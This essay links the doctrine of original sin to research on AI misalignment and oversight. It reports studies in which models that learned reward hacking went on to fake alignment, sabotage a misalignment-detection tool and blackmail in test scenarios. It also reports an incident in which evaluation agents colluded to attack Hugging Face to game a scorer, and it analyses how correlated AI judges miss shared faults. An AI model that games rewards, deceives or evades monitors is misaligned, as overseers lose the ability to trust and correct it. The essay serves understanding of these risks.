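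In those fine-tuning experiments the researchers supplied the bad behaviour, but in a study the AI company Anthropic published in November 2025, a model picked up cheating during training. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, the researchers gave a pretrained model hints about how to manipulate its rewards and then trained it in real programming environments. It learned to cheat, as they expected. It also began to reason about harmful goals, cooperate with imagined bad actors and pretend to follow safety rules, although nobody had trained it to deceive. When it helped with code for the safety study itself, it produced a weakened tool for detecting misalignment. Further training on human feedback made it behave well in chat but not in programming.

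Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced the effect with Llama 3.3, an openly available model. They gave it hints about cheating and 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, so an honest solution would fail. The models that learned to cheat eventually did so nearly 100% of the time. The researchers tested the models in 101 simulated scenarios designed to draw out misbehaviour, and in two more where a model could use blackmail to stop a company from installing a monitor or frame a colleague for a financial violation. AI models scored all of these tests, which has its own problems. Misalignment rose as the models learned to cheat. As a control, the researchers also trained models on the same problems with the loopholes closed. Models that never learned to cheat showed no such rise.

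The control models are a problem for McKenzie's proposal that programmers transmit their own depravity to the machine, because the same researchers trained both the models that went bad and the models that didn't. Human sinfulness may be a background condition, as oxygen is for fires, but it cannot explain the difference between the models, whereas the training examples and the loopholes can.

Wang and colleagues also found that training a misaligned model on only about 120 examples of secure code reduced its misalignment to almost 0% on their tests. The followers of Pelagius held that Adam harmed his descendants by setting a bad example, which they imitated, while Augustine argued that good examples alone could not cure people of sin. A model that acquires a vice from examples and loses it after 120 better ones looks more like the sinner the Pelagians described.

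The results of Dubiński and colleagues restore some support for Augustine. They trained models on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, honest conversation. The models did well on the standard questions but gave misaligned answers again when the prompt resembled the original training, for instance by asking for the answer as a piece of Python code. Mixing good and bad examples from the start had a similar effect. When a fifth of the examples were insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions, but to 22.3% when a code-like instruction was added. The limits of the test are enough to explain why an honest evaluator who used only the standard questions would have approved this model, just as an honest auditor would have passed the hospital's program because it predicted costs accurately.

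### Permission to cheat

Anthropic varied the instructions the model saw during training. The model behaved much less badly elsewhere when the instructions described reward hacking as allowed, and far worse when they strictly warned against it. Researchers call the permissive version inoculation prompting. Jose and Stastny's version told the model that its only goal was to pass the tests and that reward hacking counted as aligned behaviour. Their models still cheated, but scored about the same on misalignment as models that had never learned to cheat. The finding is not yet secure, since another replication in 2026, by Golechha and colleagues, found no measurable benefit from permission in the models they tested.

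Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, offer an explanation that has nothing to do with permission as such. When developers train a model on written examples, they penalise it by −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the text. Text with a probability of 1% costs 4.6, and text with a probability of 90% costs only 0.1. If a prompt already makes the bad behaviour likely, there is little left for the training to correct, and the model changes less in general. (Reinforcement learning works through rewards, so the arithmetic there is different, though something similar may happen.)

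Tan and colleagues' best evidence is that the technique works on habits with no moral content. They trained a model on answers that were all in Spanish and all in capital letters, with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish". When they removed the instruction after training, the model used capitals but still answered in English. The instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant", which is closer to an accusation than a permission, reduced the spread of misbehaviour from insecure code and from reward hacking. A harmless instruction of similar length and wording that did not mention the flaw in the code made no difference. An instruction seems to work when it accounts for the behaviour, whether by permitting, commanding or merely predicting it.

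A second team independently had the same idea and gave its paper the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025). The team found that the technique can also reduce reward hacking itself, sycophancy, and toxic language. Neither team seems to have needed a theory of wrongdoing to develop the technique.

Giving a model permission to misbehave during training also has side effects. Dubiński and colleagues found that instructions resembling the one used in training could bring the misbehaviour back, even when they meant the opposite. The educational control from the original study had the same weakness in GPT-4.1, where mentioning educational purposes could trigger misaligned answers. Training on the model's own outputs, or on examples that included reasoning, reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it.

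### Paul on law and transgression

In The Boston Pilot's *Why an encyclical on AI is needed*, the Catholic journalist Greg Erlandson retells these findings from a talk by Chloe Lubinski of Anthropic. He quotes her conclusion that "when it didn't interpret its behavior as bad, it didn't become bad." Erlandson doesn't connect this with sin or the Bible, but the sentence sounds a good deal like Paul's letter to the Romans, where Paul writes that where there is no law there is no transgression (4:15), and that sin found its opportunity through the commandment (7:8).

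The first of these verses fits the experiments fairly well. Cheating had different consequences when a rule forbade it than when no rule did, and the model that cheated despite strict warnings turned out worst.

Paul's claim that the command not to covet produced covetousness in him fits the models less well. If models worked like this, warnings should make them cheat more and permission should make them cheat less. But Jose and Stastny found that their models cheated with permission too, and note that permission can even speed up the learning of reward hacks. Permission mainly changed how the models behaved elsewhere.

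Paul also rejects the remedy. He asks whether people should continue in sin so that grace may abound, and answers that they certainly should not (6:1–2). For him the law is holy and exposes a disorder that was already there, so lifting the law would not cure anyone. Someone applying Romans to model training would therefore have predicted that permission to cheat would hide the disorder without removing it. Dubiński and colleagues found something like this, which is probably the strongest support these experiments give the doctrine.

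I would not give it much weight, however, because the hidden misbehaviour returns in response to such arbitrary cues.

In another of their experiments, models learned to put poison into fish recipes but not into other recipes. One of them answered ordinary questions harmlessly but gave a misaligned answer 8.7% of the time when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip. This fits poorly with Paul's account of a disordered will, which is not supposed to depend on the topic of conversation.

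Lubinski's sentence is also too simple. Jose and Stastny tested it, in effect, by first teaching a model that reward hacking is acceptable. They trained it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses. Afterwards the model described reward hacking favourably, held this view under hostile questioning, and approved of its own cheating. When it then learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than models that had not been trained on the documents. Its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the models that learned to cheat without them.

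A preacher could draw a lesson from a model that professes one thing and does another. Jose and Stastny's explanation is that the documents failed to override the model's existing association between reward hacking and misbehaviour, and may have strengthened it.

### Did the doctrine predict the spread?

In a December article for the magazine Premier Christianity, Driscoll (2025) describes the early chatbots as a mirror of total depravity. Besides Tay, he mentions its successor Sydney, which threatened users and tried to break up marriages. The article came out after both Betley's preprint and Anthropic's study, but it argues from chatbots whose failures were already famous. The mirror comparison also explains only copying, not why a model that learns to write insecure code should start recommending bank robbery.

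The doctrine of sin might have predicted emergent misalignment, depending on which orthodox view a theologian held. If sin affects the whole person, a vice in one area should be a sign of trouble in others. But Thomas Aquinas held that the virtues are connected and sins are not, since people turn away from the good in many different directions.

The secular explanation starts from associations in human text. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns to imitate many characters from its original training text, and that fine-tuning on bad code strengthens the characters who would plausibly write it, along with their other habits. They used a tool that separates a model's internal activity into distinct features. The feature that most strongly controlled misalignment in GPT-4o responded, in ordinary text, to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening this "toxic persona"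 feature made the original model misbehave, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. References to a "bad boy persona" also appeared in some of their models' written reasoning.

Researchers still disagree about the details, though the two accounts below both depend on what people wrote. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that the training also damages a model's ability to keep characters distinct. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a rival account that doesn't rely on characters, in which features that often occurred together in the original text lie close together inside the model, so training that strengthens one also strengthens its neighbours.

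The spread from cheating to other bad behavior is better evidence of what people believe about bad character than of how bad people are, so it doesn't vindicate Driscoll, even though the bad characters came from human beings. A novelist can invent a convincing villain without being one, and much of the writing that links cheating with lying and cruelty does so to condemn all three. Christian writing makes similar links, as when Romans lists envy, murder, strife, deceit and malice together (1:29). A model that learned from a culture full of such lists might behave in line with the doctrine of sin even if the doctrine were false.

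Jose and Stastny trained a model on documents that linked reward hacking with particular ethical stances, a link it had no reason to make before. When this model learned to cheat, it took on those stances. The traits that came with cheating therefore depended on what the documents had linked to it, not on a natural connection among vices. Similarly, when Tan and colleagues trained a model to express unpopular preferences in art and music, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, it became somewhat misaligned. Popular preferences had no such effect. Odd taste in music is not a sin, but people may well write about eccentrics and villains in similar ways.

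Human text also seems to do less harm than the comparison of AI to a mirror suggests. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) examined whether fine-tuning on text that people had written naturally was enough to make bad behavior spread. They found that relevant content was not enough, and that the structure of the responses or the phrasing typical of AI models played an important part.

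Cheating does not always spread in the same way. When Wang and colleagues studied reward hacking on real coding tasks, they found more deception and more sabotage of oversight, but a score of 0% on their main test of misalignment. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (2026), Qi, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic trained a large model on 80 environments they knew were hackable. The model did serious harm in simulations and gave advice on biological weapons, in both cases to satisfy a grader. It appeared aligned when there was no clear grader and nothing to gain, and the researchers found no evidence of self-preservation or sabotaged research.

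*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) reports a milder version of this. Models that had learned to hack rewards responded more to what they had learned about a grader's preferences, even in tasks unlike those they had cheated on.

A theologian can describe a model that misbehaves everywhere as an example of total depravity, and one that misbehaves only for reward as an example of what Augustine called disordered love. Since the doctrine of sin fits both patterns equally well, it did not predict either. The association account has an advantage because it can be tested by changing what appears together in the training text and seeing whether the misbehaviour spreads differently.

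### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The research nonprofit METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written by two of its members and a Redwood contractor, concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked.

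Qi and colleagues think that reward hacking in training is a plausible risk factor for incidents like this one, because their model did similar things in simulation and the version from before the reward hacking never did. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) also reports that some of the problems OpenAI set were impossible. A high score on an impossible problem can only come from an error in the scoring. This is the extreme case of the worked example, where quality is zero and the whole score comes from E.

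Some of the agents risked failing their own task in experiments that gathered information for the group, so they do not look much like Luther's sinner, curved inward on himself. A Christian realist could reply that groups are often more selfish than their members, as Niebuhr argued about nations and classes. That may be right about nations, but here it would again explain the behaviour after the fact.

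The doctrine is more useful for thinking about the people in charge. Developers have known about reward hacking for years, and it persists. If the middle form of universal corruption is true, we should expect them to excuse it and correct it late. Anthropic did not do this where the correction was easy, since it says it already uses inoculation prompting when it trains its Claude models. But closing every loophole takes far more work, and Anthropic says that reducing reward hacking becomes harder as models advance. A company that keeps training might be honestly doing its best with a hard problem, or it might be underrating the problem because slowing down would hurt its business so much. These experiments can't show which, because the researchers varied what the models learned from, not the companies' incentives.

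OpenAI did invite outsiders to investigate, and METR's report was unflattering. But the investigators had too many records to read by hand in the time available, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the hacking. They noticed no lying in its analysis but were "not confident we would have detected it."

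## AI models that grade other AI models

METR's investigators had more records than they could read, which is the usual reason for giving checking work to a language model. Developers use models as judges to mark test answers and to choose examples for training later models. Human marking is slow and expensive. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) add in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that people find it harder to spot more capable models' mistakes, and so may defer more to AI judges. Because any judge makes mistakes, developers often use several and trust the verdict when enough of them agree.

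A model judge is the closest technical counterpart to an overseer who has inherited the flaw they are supposed to catch. It learned from much the same text as the models it grades, often by similar methods, so it may have the same faults. Such overlap is hard to measure in people, but researchers can measure it in models by giving the judge and the models it grades the same questions and comparing their mistakes one by one.

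### The arithmetic of a shared flaw

Suppose three judges check a faulty system, and each passes it 20% of the time. If they fail independently, all three pass it in 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of cases.

Now suppose that in 15% of cases the fault is of a kind that none of them can see, because they all learned from sources that treat it as normal. In the other 85%, each judge independently misses the fault about 5.9% of the time. Each judge still passes the system 20% of the time, since 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.059 ≈ 0.20. But the chance that all three pass it is now

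0.15 + 0.85 × 0.059³ ≈ 0.15.

The faulty system passes almost 19 times as often, although no judge has become worse. Testing the judges one at a time would show no difference between the two panels.

Seven more judges from the same source would not help. A panel of ten independent judges would pass the system about once in ten million cases, while ten judges with the shared flaw would still pass it 15% of the time. It would be better to replace one of the original three with a judge from elsewhere, even one that misses 40% of faults of every kind. All three would then fail together about 6% of the time. (This assumes that one objection is enough to stop the system, and a poor judge with a veto will also raise false alarms.)

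All the judges in both panels are equally flawed, so the claim that all overseers are flawed is consistent with a failure rate of either 0.8% or 15%. The claim matters in practice when the judges' failures have a common cause.

Statisticians summarise the damage as an effective number of judges. If n judges make errors with an average correlation of ρ, where 0 means that their errors are unrelated and 1 that they always err together, the panel is worth

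n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. In the example ρ is about 0.71, so the three judges are worth 1.24, and no number of judges like them could be worth more than 1/0.71, or about 1.4.

### How alike the mistakes are

Any two good models will agree on most questions because both are right. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, therefore looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, and counted how often they chose the same wrong answer. On Helm, a Stanford leaderboard, 71 models had answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. Pairs agreed on the wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choice. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models and more options per question, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

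Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, but on Helm a shared company raised agreement on wrong answers by only about 2 percentage points. Accuracy had a much larger effect. In the researchers' regression, two models each one standard deviation more accurate than average would agree on wrong answers about 13 points more often than two average models. Some pairs made nearly identical mistakes. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the two were related.

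Goel and colleagues found the same trend with a stricter measure. It subtracts the agreement that two independent models of the same accuracy would show by chance and accounts for how confident each model was in its answers. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models in the same group from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, and the difficulty of the questions did not seem to explain this.

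*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measures how shared errors affect a panel of AI judges. Nine models from seven families had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. For each of 1,000 items, the right answer was the one most of 100 human annotators had chosen. The nine models were equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. When they were unanimous, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Going from five models to nine added the equivalent of only 0.22 independent judges, and the whole panel (72.0% accurate) was about as accurate as its best member (71.8%). Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

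Those models are no longer the strongest, but newer ones don't look more independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two responses in 400 pairs. Each was right more than 90% of the time. But when one was wrong, another was also wrong 64% of the time, 7.7 times the rate expected if their errors were independent. Together, the three provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges.

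Models from rival companies can have the same blind spots, so competition between the makers of these three models does not guarantee that the models will be good checks on one another. Among the six leading models that Hossain and colleagues tested, errors correlated about as strongly between companies (0.42) as among three models from Google (0.40). Anyone who favors using rivals as checks therefore also has to ask whether their models work in the same way.

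Adding five smaller, openly available models to the panel of six raised its effective size from 1.88 to 3.83, although the new models were right only about two-thirds of the time. The added independence did not always improve accuracy. The majority vote of all eleven was right in 91.5% of the pairs, compared with 93.3% for the three top models alone. On a separate set of comparisons about safety, where the top models were much weaker, the eleven did better, with 71.3% against 68.0% for the three.

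An auditor who looks only at the effective number could also mistake a worsening panel for an improving one. In one experiment, Hossain and colleagues altered the answer key so that the errors fell on pairs where a particular subgroup of judges had backed the wrong response. The panel's majority decisions became less reliable, yet its effective number rose from 3.4 independent judges to 6.0.

### Judges that favour their own kind

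A model that grades another model will tend to accept mistakes they share. Kim and colleagues used the best model from each company to grade the others, with its own answers as the key. Each judge overrated weaker models because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. It underrated stronger models because it marked correct answers wrong when it didn't know them. The underrating is a concern for anyone who hopes to supervise a more capable system with a less capable one, but it results simply from limited knowledge.

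Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark 39 models' written answers to 8,707 hard questions without an answer key. A large Qwen model, from the Chinese company Alibaba, marked a much smaller Qwen model 71% correct and a large Llama model, from Meta, 67% correct. But the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the test, 51% to the small Qwen model's 41%. All nine judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. The researchers note that this is a correlation. Proving that similarity causes the leniency would require making a model less similar to the judge without making it worse.

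A judge may prefer its own family's answers because they are better. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested for bias in four families of openly available models, with no judge grading its own text. When the researchers compared each judge's support for its relatives with its support for other models, Qwen looked heavily biased and Yi hardly biased at all, but this was mostly because Qwen's answers were good and Yi's were weak. When they instead compared different judges on the same answers, every family supported its own relatives more than the other judges did, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points.

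Much of a judge's preference for answers from its own model family seems to come from familiarity. A language model assigns a probability to each piece of text it reads, and answers from a judge's own family were about twice as predictable to the judge, piece by piece, as answers from other families. Accounting for this predictability reduced the preference by 61%.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) studied judges that did mark their own work. Eight models answered 620 questions from practising doctors, and each model then ranked all eight answers to every question with the authorship hidden. Every judge ranked its own answers higher than the other seven judges ranked them, by 1.22 places on average. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest gap, at 2.94 places. Ranking medical answers is a different task from reading the records of a cyberattack, but the result still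 raises a concern about METR's reliance on Sol.

### Shared error and self-interest

A taste for a familiar style explains why AI judges rank their own work above everybody else's, without the selfish motive of Luther's sinner, who is curved inward on himself. When Ansari and colleagues repeated part of the test with each answer's author named, the average preference fell slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15. A judge that wanted its own side to win should have favored it more once it knew which side that was. The judges may have been hiding their partiality, but so small a drop would have hidden little. They also had nothing to gain, since no reward in the test depended on whose answer came first. People can likewise mistake a familiar manner for good sense.

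In a mixed panel, self-preference may be less dangerous than a preference that all the judges share. Sol's self-preference of 2.94 places counts in only one of eight rankings, so it raises Sol's answers by about 0.37 of a place in the panel's average, and the other judges partly offset this by raising their own answers. A shared preference does not cancel out. Across the panel, an answer twice as long ranked about 1.31 places higher, after allowing for which model wrote it. Longer answers may be better, but Ansari and colleagues had not yet completed a review by doctors that could show whether they are. If they are no better, the panel has no judge without the preference to correct the ranking.

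This counts against a simple use of the doctrine of sin. A theologian could reply that original sin is also a claim about a common source, so human overseers should fail together just as models that learned from the same text do. But a common source does damage on this scale only if it produces the same mistake in the same case. If each person inherited a tendency to favour themselves, the resulting mistakes would be more like Sol's preference for Sol, which other judges can outvote. Statistical methods can measure which mistakes coincide and how often. Augustine gives no reason to expect that more accurate judges make more similar errors, or that adding a few mediocre models might improve a panel of excellent ones.

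The doctrine applies more to the people who choose the judges. A panel of similar models tends to agree, which suits a company that wants to release a product. Kohli recommends that developers routinely calculate the effective number of judges, and found that about 200 items with trusted answers are enough for a stable estimate. Since the check takes little work, it is a fair test of whether people correct a known error when doing so is easy. If the middle form of universal corruption is true, many developers will keep citing unanimous verdicts as strong evidence and sincerely believe that they don't need the check. None of these studies looked at what developers do. Human auditors paid by the firms they inspect are a clearer test, because they have a stake in the verdict.

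Kohli counts a model as wrong when it disagrees with the majority of the annotators, so any fault that the models share with most people counts as a correct answer. On the items that all nine models got wrong, about half of the confusions were cases where the models saw a contradiction and most people did not. The models can't have picked up this quirk from people in general, because most people didn't have it. Kohli estimates that human panels are roughly twice as independent as the models, but does so by treating the annotators as interchangeable and measuring them against their own majority.

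A study of this design could not find a blind spot that everybody shares. This is the closest the evidence comes to the theologians' worry, and a secular critic can share that worry, since the actuaries who approved the hospital's program also had a faulty answer key. The doctrine adds a reason to expect the key to favour whoever wrote it. Annotators comparing pairs of sentences had no reason to favour either side, but a company that writes its own definition of a harmful answer has a reason to favour itself. Outsiders could check the hospital's key against medical records, but there is often no similar way to check whether an answer is harmful, so the key has to be somebody's judgement.

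## Pollution auditors paid by the firms they inspect

Someone else can re-measure the dust that an auditor reports from a factory chimney, but judgements about AI safety can rarely be checked this way. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, used repeat measurements in the Indian state of Gujarat to find out how often auditors passed plants that were over the limit, both when the plants paid them and when somebody else did.

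This experiment distinguishes between the explanations of failure better than the earlier cases do, because the researchers changed the auditors' incentives and observed the same audit firms under both systems. If bad incentives explain false audits, most of the lying should stop when the payment changes. If the strong form of universal corruption is true, changing the payment should achieve little. The middle form predicts that reporting will improve greatly, but that some false reports will remain that no flaw in the new incentives can explain.

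### How the plants bought their audits

In 1996 the Gujarat High Court ordered plants with a high potential for pollution to submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor. The auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the waste water and the boiler chimney, and sent a report to the plant and to the state's pollution regulator.

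The court had tried to limit conflicts of interest. An audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row, and each of its teams could audit at most 15 plants a year. The regulator recertified the teams every two years and could strike off an auditor who filed false reports. But a plant could still shop around for a lenient auditor, and a strict auditor could expect to lose business.

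Plants that stayed under the old system reported paying about 24,000 rupees per audit (roughly $480 at the time), while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. At that price, many auditors were probably not taking all the readings. Before the study began, the regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable.

The legal limit for dust was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors reported that 93% of plants were within it, and that 73% of all plants were between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself. When engineers from independent colleges measured the same kind of chimneys at the same plants, 59% of the readings were over the limit and only 19% fell in that range. Across all the pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

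Duflo and colleagues considered two innocent explanations for so many readings just under the limit. Plants might clean up only as much as the law required, or the industry might have persuaded the regulator to set the limit at a level the plants already met. In either case the engineers' readings should also have bunched just under the limit, but they did not.

### The reform

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. For 2009 and 2010 the researchers moved a randomly chosen half of them to a new system:

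- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover real measurements and leave a small profit.
- College engineers made unannounced visits to re-measure a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

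The rate of false passes fell by 23 percentage points, or about 81%. The reform changed how auditors behaved and did not merely attract more honest people. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when they worked under the new system.

Because the four changes came as a package, the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. But reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when the bonus for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect. There is also tentative evidence that audit firms whose work the engineers had recently checked became more accurate at plants outside the reform, perhaps because they realised that someone might check those audits too.

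About six months after the last audits, average pollution at the reformed plants was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group enlarge this estimate, which falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers cap the extreme readings. Almost all of the reduction was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit barely changed.

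The regulator's use of penalties explains this pattern. It threatened closure or cut off the power in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant was slightly over the limit, but in more than 70% where a plant exceeded it tenfold. Honest reports therefore put the worst polluters at high risk of these penalties and moderate polluters at little risk. Without penalties to back it, an audit reform might have produced accurate reports without reducing river pollution.

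### The false reports that remained

This case is evidence against the strong form of universal corruption, which claims that no arrangement can contain the damage. Four administrative changes removed most of the false passes within two years, though nobody replaced the auditors or improved their characters. Duflo and colleagues warn that the results might fade over a longer period, for instance if the engineers began colluding with the auditors. That would be a reason to keep watching the engineers, but it would hardly restore the strong claim.

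Some misreporting remained, as the middle form predicts. The reform cut the rate of false passes by 23 points from the original 29, leaving about 5 points when calculated from unrounded figures. When the researchers reweighted the data to allow for plants that had filed no report, the reform's effect shrank to about 19 points, which would leave rather more false passes. The remaining misreporting was about 11 points for water pollutants and zero for air pollutants, where the auditors passed plants no more often than the engineers did.

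The dust readings are harder to interpret. Under the reform, auditors still placed 39% of them just under the limit, compared with 14% of the engineers' readings. But since the auditors were no longer passing too many plants on air pollution as a whole, much of this excess probably came from plants that were well under the limit. An auditor who writes 140 for a chimney that emits 60 doesn't help the plant but avoids the work of taking a sample, which is closer to sloth than to bribery.

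An economist can explain the remaining false reports without appealing to sin, because the new incentives were not entirely sound. Duflo and colleagues estimate that taking real measurements cost an auditor an extra 26,000 rupees per audit, while the gap between the highest and lowest rates of pay was 17,500 rupees. An auditor who cared only about money would therefore have made about 8,500 rupees more by inventing the readings and accepting the lowest rate.

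It is harder to explain why so many auditors reported honestly. They may have feared losing their certification or their place in the scheme, or they may have preferred to do the job properly once no client was paying them to do it badly. The experiment can't distinguish these motives. A theologian who expects some self-favouring to survive every repair should at least notice that most of these auditors gave up a profitable fraud that the repair still allowed.

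The Gujarat study does not test the doctrine's more distinctive prediction, that disclosure and better contracts work less well on people who deceive themselves, because an auditor who invents a reading knows it is invented. The researchers mention an argument by Max Bazerman and other psychologists that auditors deeply involved in a client's interests cannot stay impartial. Auditors who make three one-day visits a year to measure fixed quantities have little opportunity to become that involved, while a safety reviewer who spends months inside a company judging whether its precautions are good enough has much more.

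### Hume, Madison and public choice

Political thinkers assumed that overseers would be self-interested long before anyone ran such an experiment. David Hume argued in an essay of 1741 that anyone designing a constitution should suppose every man to be a knave who cares only for his private interest. He added that it was strange for a maxim to be true in politics when it was false in fact. He explained that honour restrains people who act alone, but a man who acts with a party can be sure of its approval whenever he serves its interests. Niebuhr later said something similar about groups, but Hume did not accept the doctrine of original sin.

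In number 51 of *The Federalist* (1788), James Madison argued for setting ambition against ambition. He reasoned that no government would be necessary if men were angels, but that a government run by men over men has to control the governed, and then itself. He thought that elections were the main control on a government, and that rivalry between its branches was also needed as a precaution. His argument may owe something to theology, since his teacher at Princeton, John Witherspoon, was a Presbyterian minister, but readers can follow it without sharing Witherspoon's beliefs.

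Public choice, a school of economics that James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock helped to found in the 1960s, assumes that officials and voters pursue their own interests much as shoppers and companies do. A regulator may want a larger budget, a quiet life or a later job in the industry. Duflo and colleagues tested a prediction of this kind when they asked whether industry had influenced the pollution limit.

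### Hurwicz's endless row of guards

If the engineers who checked Gujarat's auditors could also become corrupt, someone would have to check the engineers. The economist Hurwicz (2007) took up this problem in his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* The title comes from the Roman satirist Juvenal, who doubted that a husband could trust the guards he set over his wife. In Plato's *Republic*, by contrast, Socrates' companion Glaucon finds it absurd that a guardian should need a guard. If Juvenal is right, every guard needs another guard, and no society can supply an endless series of them.

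Hurwicz restated the problem in terms of game theory. An institution's rules list the legal moves and their results, but people can also make illegal moves, so they are playing a larger game than the one the lawmakers designed. Enforcement succeeds when illegal moves are less attractive than legal ones in this larger game, so a rule that rewards honest people can still fail if lying brings a larger reward.

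Hurwicz offered several ways to stop the regress. Sometimes a physical device can enforce a rule, such as the spikes that slash the tyres of drivers who leave a car park by the wrong exit. Some guardians, whom he called intervenors, have ethical standards that rule out corruption and enough power to discourage it in others. He thought such people were real, though perhaps rare, and gave some judges as an example. Where officials are elected, voters can act as the top-level guardians by removing a supervisor who tolerates corruption. Ambition can help even without elections. He described an agency whose staff took bribes and passed a share up to their supervisors, until higher officials set up a sting operation and advanced their own careers through the arrests.

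Hurwicz also imagined a circle of three guards, in which the second watches the first, the third watches the second, and the first watches the third. This works, he said, if being watched makes a guard truthful. But it may not, because three guards with a common interest could agree to share the treasure.

Even if everyone is corrupt, a limited number of checkers can deter fraud. Suppose a false report is worth 100,000 rupees to a plant, and the auditor and every checker above the auditor would each keep quiet for 30,000. If any one of them can expose the fraud, the plant has to bribe them all. With four of them, the bribes would total 120,000 rupees, and the fraud would no longer be profitable.

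The calculation holds only if the plant has to bribe each guard separately. If the guards all profit when the plant does, they already want it to pass and the plant doesn't need to bribe any of them. A hundredth guard then adds no more protection than a tenth AI judge with the same blind spot as the other nine.

### What the doctrine of sin adds to these theories

The doctrine of sin does not add the assumption that overseers look after themselves. Hume and Buchanan built on that assumption without the doctrine, and Duflo and colleagues were also suspicious of their own checkers, without mentioning theology.

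Hume offered his maxim as a rule for designers and thought it false as a description of people. A believer in the middle form thinks something like it is true, since even people who aren't knaves favour their own interests without noticing. The two positions lead to nearly the same advice about contracts and inspections, but they could differ on Hurwicz's intervenors. A designer who believes in such people may be tempted to exempt them from checking, whereas the doctrine implies that an honest judge or a public-spirited evaluator will also drift towards self-interest if left alone.

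Hume's rule forbids the same exemption if designers apply it consistently. But it treats the honest judge as a possible crook, and people of good character tend to resent that. Glaucon's laughter at the idea of guarding a guardian has some of this resentment in it. A doctrine that treats the person who orders a check as just as suspect as the person who undergoes it might make checks easier to accept. A secular organisation could get the same practical benefit from the psychology of self-serving bias.

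### Who chooses and pays the AI auditors

In 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require outside audits of companies that build the most powerful AI models. The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, passed the Senate by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). It applies to developers with annual revenues above $500 million that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. From 2028, each must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with the Act's safety rules. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls this requirement the most significant difference from California's and New York's laws, which don't require audits.

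Illinois law includes some protections for auditors' independence. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the audit's results. The report must disclose conflicts of interest and name the people who worked on it. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, and decides whether to rehire it the next year. These arrangements failed in Gujarat, and the Illinois audit rules lack even Gujarat's three-year limit on serving the same client.

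| Overseer | Who chooses | Who pays | Who checks the overseer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat auditor, old system | The plant | The plant | The regulator, but very little |
| Gujarat auditor, reformed system | The researchers, at random | A central pool | Engineers, who re-measured a fifth of the readings |
| Illinois AI auditor | The developer | The developer | Nobody has to repeat any of the work |
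| California registered AI auditor | No rule in the official summary | No rule in the official summary | A state agency, which can investigate and strike off |

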